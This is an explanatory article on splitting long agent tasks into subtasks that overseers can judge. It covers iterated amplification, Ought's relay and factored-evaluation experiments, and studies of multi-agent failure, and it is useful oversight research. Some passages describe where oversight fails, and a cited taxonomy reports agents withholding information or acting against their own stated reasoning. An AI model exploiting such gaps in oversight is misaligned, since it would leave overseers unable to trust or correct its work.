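# Decomposing long-horizon agent tasks into subtasks that can be overseen

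## What an agent task is and what iterated amplification assumed

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools, reads what they return, and repeats this until it has finished a task. Such agents write software and administer computer systems, doing jobs that would take a skilled person hours. Someone has to judge this work to decide whether to accept it and to provide the training signal for the next model. Judging gets harder as the jobs get longer. An expert can usually tell whether a one-page answer is right, but may need about as long to check a record of several hundred commands on a live system as to do the job.

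Iterated amplification is a 2018 proposal for training models on work that is too hard to judge as a whole. An overseer, which can be a person, a model or both, splits the work into pieces simple enough to judge. Copies of a model do the pieces, and a new model trains on the combined result. The method was developed mainly for answering questions. An agent also answers questions, but it changes its environment along the way, which makes splitting its work a different problem.

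### The agent loop

At each turn of the loop, the model reads its context, which contains the instructions, its earlier reasoning, and the tool calls so far with their outputs. It then produces either a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query, or a final result. If it produces a tool call, a program wrapped around the model executes the call, appends the output to the context, and runs the model again. The whole record of reasoning, actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

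Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, supply a notation for this. Their system, ToolMaker, turns code that scientists publish with their papers into tools that a language model can call. They describe its state at any moment as a pair (h, e). Here h is the conversation history and e is the environment state, meaning everything outside the model that its actions can read or change, such as files and databases. An agent is then a function

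(h, e) → (h_T, e_T, r)

which takes a history and an environment, runs for T steps, and leaves a longer history, a possibly altered environment and a return value r. At step t the model reads h_t and picks an action a_t. Executing a_t on e_t yields an observation o_t and a new environment e_{t+1}, and the action and the observation both join the history.

The model never reads e directly. It receives only the observations it requests, so if a file has changed since the agent last opened it, the next choice is based on the old version. The return value also covers only some of what happened. An agent can return "all records copied" when a tenth of them are missing from the final environment. Wölflein and colleagues also separate read-only actions, which leave e unchanged, from write actions, which may change it. A bare model call changes only h.

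ToolMaker avoids much of the difficulty by running in a Docker container, a sealed software environment that a program can save and reload. Before each new attempt at a tool, the system restores e to a copy saved just after installation. It also cuts h back to just after the model wrote its plan, then adds short summaries of the failed attempts and the code it is about to try. Many agents work on systems that nobody can restore this way.

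In a hypothetical example, the migration task, a subscription company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database, update the billing code to match, email the customers about the change, and delete the old database. The task takes about 200 steps, each consisting of one tool call and its output. The agent has a shell, read and write access to both databases, an editor and test runner for the billing code, and an email service account. It can fix most of its mistakes by reverting a bad code change or, while the old database still exists, copying a garbled record again. Two steps are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects with reasonable effort or expense. Nobody can recall the emails once they are sent, and deleting the old database also deletes its backups.

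### How long agents now work

The usual measure of how long a task an AI model can complete is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as a function of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in that paper. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

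The interval is that wide because the test suite had too few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the version METR (2026) released in January, only 31 take people eight hours or longer. In May, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The human times are also rough. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this might lower the frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

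METR published another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

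A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's definition of a single task matters more here. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So the tasks at the top of the scale are there partly because the easiest kind of splitting, giving independent parts to separate workers, doesn't work well on them.

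In other respects METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list: a program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and very few are "punishing". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real tasks connect to other tasks and that their goals shift as people work. The horizons are decent evidence that agents can finish long jobs in a sandbox, but they provide very little evidence about jobs where mistakes have lasting effects.

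OpenAI's figures for its own research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's because the tasks and scoring differ. But both sets are rising, and both cover tasks long enough that reading the whole trajectory takes a lot of work.

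### Iterated amplification, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that lack a direct training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But there is no program to score a proposed transit system, and no single person can understand enough of the problem to grade the proposal. The paper builds a training signal for such tasks from the signals for easier ones.

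One of their test problems shows the cycle in its smallest form. The task is to find where item x ends up after 64 items are shuffled 13 times by the same rule σ.

1. The overseer H cannot answer directly but knows how to split the question: six shuffles, six more, then one. H asks a copy of the model X where x lands after six, and gets y.
2. H asks another copy where y lands after six, and gets z.
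3. H looks up where a single shuffle takes z and gives that as the answer. H and the copies of X working together are the amplified overseer, written Amplify^H(X).
4. X trains to give the same answer to the original question in one go, with no splitting. This is distillation: training one model to reproduce what a slower or larger system did.
5. The improved X takes the place of the old one. Now H can ask about 27 shuffles, because X handles 13.

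Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of essays on the scheme, included an outline by Ajeya Cotra, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. With A[t] for the model after round t, her cycle comes to

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

The growth can be steep. Suppose H asks five subquestions each time and every distillation is perfect. If A[0] is as good as one H, then A[1] matches a team of six (H plus five helpers), A[2] a team of 31, and A[4] a team of 781. Real distillation loses something in each round, so these figures are upper limits. Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network learned to predict the moves chosen by a slower search that the network itself guided. Amplification has no equivalent of Go's rules for determining who has won, so the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the answers.

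Human time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines the answers. Four processes run in parallel. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records the transcripts; H′ trains on those transcripts; H′ and X together answer far more questions; and X trains on the resulting question-answer pairs. X keeps changing, so H′ has to keep learning how H would respond to it. The splitting serves only to produce training data. The finished model need not solve problems by following the overseer's steps, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't.

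Cotra lists what must hold for iterated amplification to be safe and useful. Neither distillation nor amplification can introduce aims that the overseer lacks, even though amplification has many copies working together. At least some people must also be able to reach very high capability by delegating, given enough time and helpers. This last condition is close to the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that complex thinking can be done through many small, self-contained subtasks. The non-profit Ought later tested this hypothesis with people.

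The 2018 experiments tested much less than this. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems: repeated shuffles, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over a pattern with wildcards, finding the shortest path in a graph, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to. On all five, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary supervised training on the correct answers, at roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per problem, where supervised training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But the overseer was a hand-written algorithm, the problems all had known solutions that the researchers pretended not to have, and the starting set of questions already covered every subquestion that would come up. X also learned by copying answers, although Christiano and colleagues suspected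 that many important applications would need a learned reward. They say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments do establish that the training loop can be stable when the splitting is sound, which was not obvious in advance because X's training targets change whenever X improves.

The key assumption in the paper's argument for real tasks is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The paper suggests that this is easier than running a human team because the copies have no careers or rivalries, they can work one after another, and the collaboration can be inefficient as long as it helps at all. Even if ten copies did only ten per cent better than one, X would still have something to learn from.

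OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives the example of a person who has to defend a network of servers and routers. The person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The third part cannot start until the first two have reported, and it can only be as good as their reports. If the copy working on routers leaves out a weakness because it looks harmless on its own, the copy looking for interactions will not see that it becomes serious in combination with a fault on a server. The job therefore does not divide into independent parts, even when the copies only answer questions. If they also patch machines while they look, a new firewall rule on a router may cut a server off from its security updates before anyone has considered interactions.

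### What question answering lets an overseer ignore

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use amplification for tasks like network security and economic policy, but started with question answering. In the notation above, a subquestion is a call that starts with a nearly empty history and leaves the environment unchanged, so everything worth judging is in r.

The first problem this hides is how to pass context between copies. In the shuffling problem, the second copy needs only the symbol y from the first, and H includes it in the next question. The 2018 method allows for large contexts, such as a hundred-page design document, by letting H look at small parts and split the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. But that document is finished before anyone asks about it, whereas an agent produces much of its context as it works. By step 120 of the migration task, it has learned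 that some customers have two accounts, that one script fails on accented names, and that a column called "status" means something different in the old database. A fresh copy that takes over the billing code needs some of this, and whoever writes its instructions has to guess which parts.

Subtasks also change the environment that other subtasks depend on. Asking where x lands after six shuffles does not alter σ, so H can ask the question twice, or in a different order, and compare the answers. H loses this option when subtasks include write actions. If one subtask copies the customer records and converts renewal dates from local time to universal time, while another changes the billing code and tests it on a sample taken before the conversion, each can pass its own check and the two together can still charge some customers a day early. Repeating the second subtask would not be a reliable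 check either, because it would now start from a different e.

The last difference is how much harm a bad result can do. At the beginning of training in the 2018 experiments, X answers at random, but this does no harm because H can ignore useless subanswers. When subanswers contradict each other, H can return a question mark. The argument that collaboration only has to help at all depends on H being able to discard bad help safely, so that adding a helper rarely makes things worse. An agent that has emailed 40,000 people the wrong price can't undo this by discarding the result. One bad subtask can leave things worse than if the job had never begun, and each extra helper is then also another chance of damage.

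One reply is to turn the agent task back into questions by asking the amplified overseer at every step, "Given this history and this environment, what should the agent do next?" The scheme allows this, and it deals with irreversible steps because the overseer answers before the agent acts. But the migration task would need about 200 such questions, each about a longer history than the one before. The overseer would also have to rate each action by what it expects to follow, as some methods for training agents on approval do. Even if all 200 steps look sensible, the database can still end up with missing records. The overseer can check whether the records arrived only at the end of a stretch of work, which is a reason to judge pieces larger than one action and smaller than the whole job.

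A subtask is such a piece: a part of the task with its own goal and end point, given to one agent or one model call. It is overseeable if an overseer can judge its result and its side effects reliably, for less than it would cost to do the work. For question answering, that comes down to whether r is easy to check. For an agent, the differences above add conditions:

- The instructions, together with the parts of the environment they point to, contain what the agent needs to do the subtask and what the overseer needs to judge it. Neither has to reconstruct the history of the whole job.
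- The overseer can see what the subtask changed as well as what it reported, and no other subtask was changing the same things in the meantime.
- If the overseer rejects the result, someone can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost. Where that is impossible, the verdict comes before the action.

These are matters of degree, and a subtask can meet one and badly fail another. Overseeable subtasks are also easy to confuse with self-contained ones, which someone could do and judge without knowing the wider task. The billing change is not self-contained, because it depends on dozens of discoveries about the old data, but an overseer can easily check a good deal of it by running last month's invoices through the old code and the new and comparing the totals. To oversee the deletion of the old database, the overseer has to know whether anything still depends on it, and the answer lies in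 the 190-odd earlier steps. This subtask looks self-contained because the instruction fits on one line, the agent needs a single command, and anyone can confirm afterwards that the database is gone.

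## Ought's experiments on splitting work among people

Ought tested the factored cognition hypothesis on people in 2018 and 2019. For the hypothesis to hold, a group must be able to keep splitting a complex task until every piece is self-contained. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem and doesn't know that it concerns physics should be able to do any one piece. Ordinary teamwork is different because everyone knows the overall task, as when engineers divide up the design of an electric car.

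Ought used people because the language models of the time were too weak. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes training GPT-2 on human examples of splitting up estimation questions, such as how many cells an adult frog of a certain species has. The model split a question the same way a person had only 15% of the time.

The limits on time and context came from iterated amplification, which starts with a model that imitates a person. Training that model takes many samples of human work, and samples of ten minutes are much easier to collect than samples of ten years. Short turns also stop anyone from building up an understanding that exists only in their head. Whatever one person passes to the next has to be in writing, where an overseer can read it. In principle a group working this way can run any algorithm, but it was unclear whether people with a few minutes each could come up with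 the right steps. Ought expected particular trouble with problems from the middle of a maths textbook, which a reader solves with intuitions from the earlier chapters. A group of newcomers would have to replace those intuitions with explicit steps.

### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a programming relay for Ought. Each player had ten minutes to work on a problem before a new player, who had seen none of the previous work, took over. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The players shared an online code editor and a Google document for notes. The first player received only the problem, and the relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could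 confirm automatically.

Ought recruited 103 volunteer programmers, who started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. Of the 40 problems, 25 had chains of more than five people. Ought estimated that one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but most problems got little attention. At 47 hours of total work, Ought counted 281 attempts, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Many of the 36 unsolved problems had therefore received no more time than one person would have wanted, and players spent part of that time reading what earlier players had left.

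On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts failed with an answer that was off by 0.00000001. On another, Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's code and got the right answer. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number had already used, and one line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused. The bug was still in the code when it reached the last player. Ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size and find the bug, which Ought thinks probably contributed to the chain's failure.

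Players did best when the notes gave them a clear next step. One player recalled a problem where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading. Players also began using square brackets and strikethrough to mark which parts of their notes a newcomer could skip. In one chain, several players spent their turns cleaning up the document. Ought listed other habits that seemed to help, such as writing tests for parts of the problem and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start.

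The relay is the closest of Ought's designs to agent work because the notes and code persisted from one player to the next. In the notation for agents, each player started with an almost empty history h but inherited the environment e. An agent that takes over the billing code in the migration task likewise inherits the files, including any mistakes in them. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so the time limit would constrain it much less, but it too can only use what the notes contain. The relay was still easier than most agent work because a website checked the final answer automatically and nothing the players did was irreversible.

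The relay cannot show how much efficiency is lost by splitting up work. Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and most of the relays never finished, so they have no finishing times to compare. Some players could not have solved a Project Euler problem under any conditions. Most also played only a few turns, and Ought found that people needed several attempts before they learned to leave the next player in a better position instead of trying to reach the answer themselves. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

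### Question trees in Mosaic

Mosaic, a web app that Ought built for splitting questions, followed iterated amplification more closely. Each participant saw one workspace with one question, and could answer it or break it into subquestions. Each subquestion went to somebody else in a new workspace, who could not see the rest of the tree of questions. Each workspace had a time budget, and the participant could give part of it to a subquestion.

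In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, and the groups finished only a few. If those hours are elapsed time, as the one-hour limit on sessions suggests, the groups spent several times as many person-hours.

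The time limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could go in and out of a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. It also brought in "oracles", participants with full background knowledge and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. This saved time, but a tree with oracles tests only the splits the experimenters already thought doubtful. Ought described factored cognition at this stage as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve the reading questions reliably, but suspected it had not yet reached the hard part.

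### From splitting the work to splitting the judging

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split the work to having them split the evaluation of it. A participant who might previously have had to list the nouns in a sentence would now say which of two proposed answers was better.

Ought gave several reasons for the change. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from tiny subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting the work itself had required extremely large trees of subtasks for any interesting task. The change also suited training. A demonstration shows a model what good work looks like, but not how much worse a slightly different attempt is. Judging between two attempts provides that information, so the judgment can serve as a reward.

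The switch also made the experiments more relevant to overseeing agents. If someone can let a capable agent do the whole job and then divide up the checking, they have little reason to make it work in ten-minute pieces. Checking afterward works only if none of the agent's actions need approval first.

In the 2019 design, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, fewer than the review contained. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started another round, in which a different judge had to work out which expert had answered that question honestly. Neither expert could misquote the review, so judges could rely on the quotations.

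By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants who played it as a game developed tricks for album reviews, but few that would carry over to other questions. Skilled participants still made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and take a vote. The trees also stayed large. After more than two months, 22 people had worked on one tree with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and its top-level question still had no answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts chose a single branch to explore and conceded everything else.

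### One step of an argument per judge

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler test with no back-and-forth between judge and experts. It wrote out complete arguments about film reviews and showed each judge a single step.

An expert on Ought's staff read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then argued for it either way. At depth 1, the argument consisted of quotations supporting the claim. At depth 2, it consisted of subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.

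At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with its subclaims, and others saw one subclaim with its quotations. They estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true, given what they saw. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile and passed the step if the result was above a threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the more sceptical judges. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The main analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments.

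| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: quotations | Depth 2: subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Share of all verdicts that were right | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and always answering "false" would have done about as well. With evidence, judges rarely accepted false claims, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. The argument is split only in the step from depth 1 to depth 2, and judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Ought says the results do not show a significant difference between the two depths, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

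These figures are also biased upward, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. Accuracy at depth 2 falls to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

The settings mattered this much because the judges disagreed. Given the same step and evidence, some thought the claim very likely and others very unlikely. The judges also tended to believe claims, and even for false ones their average estimate was usually above 50%. The best setting at depth 2 amounted to using the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step.

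Requiring every step to pass makes judges more likely to reject a sound argument the longer it is. The depth-2 arguments had about four steps on average. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will accept a sound four-step argument 66% of the time. Ought hoped to eventually use depth-5 trees, which would have around 150 steps with the same branching. Judges would then have to pass sound steps about 99.5% of the time to accept even half of the true claims.

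Some of the errors came from judging a piece out of context. Under one setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. Often a quotation q made a false claim S look plausible although the full text t ruled it out:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "kids" and "brats". The critic meant they were immature adults, and the review mentioned that one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and the opposing expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation. An overseer who reads one stretch of an agent's log has the same difficulty when the fact that changes its meaning is elsewhere.

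Ought listed further weaknesses. The people who wrote the claims knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to pick claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Many judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded those who said this had affected them. The programme ended without a follow-up to fix these problems. Ought (2020) explained later that year that it had ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Ought later argued for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes.

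### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the relay in an argument against problem factorization, his term for this family of methods. He called the essay an uncharitable rant and said his considered views were kinder.

Companies and governments often split up cognitive work, and Wentworth thinks they do it badly. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still perform poorly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's work meets another's. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who was also an expert in contract law. Nobody has found a good general solution to problems like this, even though large sums of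 money are at stake.

Wentworth thought the relay fit the same pattern. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand, and it can describe only a few cases because only four problems were solved. It also doesn't fit Prize Strings, where players did build on earlier work.

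He accepts that some work splits well, and gives production lines as an example. He objects to making splitting the main plan for aligning AI, because every subproblem would then have to split in turn, and one that doesn't could ruin the result. When a reader pointed out that large companies achieve things individuals can't, he replied that a hundred people naturally get more done in a month than one person does, and that the test is whether they can do it when nobody does a large share of the thinking. Another reader, who had worked on hardware projects, said that ten engineers can design something better than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other. This reader said the project would fail if they were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

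Wentworth also argued that a tree of well-meaning people can produce bad answers. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the question and sends back an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. Everyone in between has to choose what to pass on, so the messages that reach the top are the ones people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true. He said he would be a lot more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments. Agents with tools often can, so this objection is weaker for them.

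Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the comparison with bureaucracies misses important differences. Bureaucrats often don't share their organisation's goals, but there would be much less politics among copies of a model that is just trying to do the task. A human organisation has to teach its working methods to every member, but someone only has to work out the methods once for all copies of a model. Amplification could also work at a much larger scale. If each copy asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate, however roughly, an organisation of 2^100 agents.

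Wentworth accepted the point about working methods and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. He rejected the rest, arguing that models that imitate people would also imitate their bad habits, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The point about working methods applies to the relay, whose players started without an agreed method. Shah thought, without much confidence, that they could have done significantly better with one.

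Wei Dai argued in the same discussion that economic models of why organisations are inefficient mostly depend on people wanting different things, and that most of the inefficiency disappears if everyone in the model wants the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. People who share a goal may still not know what the others know or how much trouble a request will cause them. In the migration task, two copies of the same model can have exactly the same goal, but the one that edits the billing code may still lack the information that the other has converted the renewal dates.

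The relay's poor results do little to settle this dispute, because Shah had expected them too. Before anyone played, he predicted that the format would slow people down more than fiftyfold on one hard Project Euler problem, to over 250 person-hours. He thought it plausible that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth player would ignore the first four and see the answer independently.

Shah also thought Ought chose experiments that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, rather than ones that would count against factored cognition if they failed. That is why it talked about tasks as hard as having people who had not read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. He didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks, such as automating common ways of splitting a task, and he thought iterated amplification could work even if no such group ever did. The failures are therefore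 weak evidence against the hypothesis, although there were no clear successes to support it either.

Overseeing agents doesn't require the full hypothesis to be true. Overseers can give an agent hours of work and much of the wider context, and if part of a task can't be split, they can leave it whole and look for another way to check it.

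## Deciding whether to split a task

Splitting a task among several agents may get it done better or faster, because they can work at the same time and each starts with an uncluttered context. It can also make the work easier to oversee, by giving the overseer smaller pieces to judge. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, found that a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have mostly responded by scoring individual steps.

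These purposes can conflict. Ten agents might finish a job sooner than one, but leave the overseer with ten trajectories to read and mistakes that only appear when someone combines the results. An overseer might also prefer to judge two pieces of work separately when a single agent would do them better together because it remembers why it made each choice.

A single agent can avoid the conflict by doing the subtasks in succession, keeping its context, and stopping after each one for a check. Ought did something similar when it stopped splitting the work and split the judging instead. Most experiments on splitting tasks vary the number of agents and count correct results, so they provide much more evidence about performance than about oversight.

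### One agent against several on the same budget

A group of agents often uses more computation than a single agent, so a better result may only reflect the extra computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect by giving every arrangement of agents the same tools, prompts and budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model produces as it works). They tested 260 configurations, each combining an arrangement, a benchmark and one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

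They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. Independent agents don't communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results before combining them. Decentralized agents debate as equals. The hybrid arrangement adds some direct messages between subagents to the centralized one.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
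|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's research | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

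An orchestrator raised success on the finance tasks from 35% to 63%. Debate did best on web research (a relative change of +9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all the benchmarks and group arrangements, the average relative change was −0.3%.

The finance tasks gained from splitting because their parts were independent. One subagent could read regulatory news, another company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, while a single agent searched one source after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can craft a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting. The orchestrated group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added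 nothing but messages that used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also expect additional agents to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold fit 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But debate helped on Workbench, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and the term for this effect in their regression is no longer significant once they account for having only six benchmarks. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. If it holds, splitting to improve performance should help with fewer of these tasks as models improve, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

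The tasks were also short. A single agent took about seven turns on average, compared with about 200 steps in the migration task, so the study provides little evidence about tasks too long for one agent's context. For the two software benchmarks, each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, which is too few to distinguish a 3% loss from no loss. A 3% loss, if real, might be acceptable in exchange for work that is easier to oversee, but halving the success rate, as in PlanCraft, would not be.

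On web research, groups with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, for all three companies' models. This result is relevant to iterated amplification, where the overseer may be weaker than the copies it directs. But the scores count correct final answers, so they don't measure whether a weak orchestrator can recognise bad work.

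*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison for questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets for thinking, single agents matched or beat the groups in three model families. The paper's explanation draws on the data processing inequality from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything one agent has read, and M a message written from C alone. Then

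I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context behind it, and a short one will usually contain less. But the inequality covers only what information is available, not how well a model uses it. A model that overlooks a fact in a long context may still do better with a short message that states it.

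Coordination also takes more work as groups grow. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7 turns for one agent, 28 with an orchestrator and 44 for the hybrid arrangement. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tracked token use as groups of agents built applications. Use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use kept rising beyond that, so a group of eight doesn't necessarily use the fewest tokens overall.

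### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each arrangement amplifies errors, with a single agent set at 1. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the number of wrong answers. They put the corresponding ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor didn't significantly predict success on its own once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

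Still, the ranking makes sense, because independent agents' mistakes go straight into the combined output, whereas an orchestrator has a chance to catch them. With an orchestrator, errors where an agent overlooked something already established fell from a baseline of 16–25% to 8%. New errors also appeared, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 2% with a plain orchestrator and 12% in the hybrid arrangement.

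Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked from the records of failed runs. They studied seven open-source systems on more than 200 tasks, with records that averaged over 15,000 lines. Three annotators initially disagreed about what had gone wrong, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After they refined the definitions, it reached 0.88. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories:

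- Specification and system design accounted for about 42% of failures. Agents ignored the task's requirements, repeated finished steps, or didn't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for 37%. Agents failed to ask for clarification, withheld information, or did something other than what their own reasoning called for.
- Verification accounted for 21%. Agents stopped too early, or checked the result badly or not at all.

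Six of the systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, although they ran on different benchmarks and used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, reports that a later version of the dataset has 1,642 records.

The taxonomy doesn't show how many of these failures splitting caused, because a single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early. Splitting can prevent some of them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that repeated steps and lost conversation history do not arise in the same form when each agent holds its own context. Other failures appear only when agents have information that other agents cannot see.

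Overseers can't count on noticing when a group of agents has failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. When several models judged the same outputs, they disagreed about what had gone wrong, even though they were given the correct answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability estimate even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

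Checking each agent's work would catch some failures, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. So an overseer who splits a task still needs to check the combined result. Splitting helps the overseer only if the separate checks make the final check easier or catch mistakes it would miss.

### Reading tasks and writing tasks

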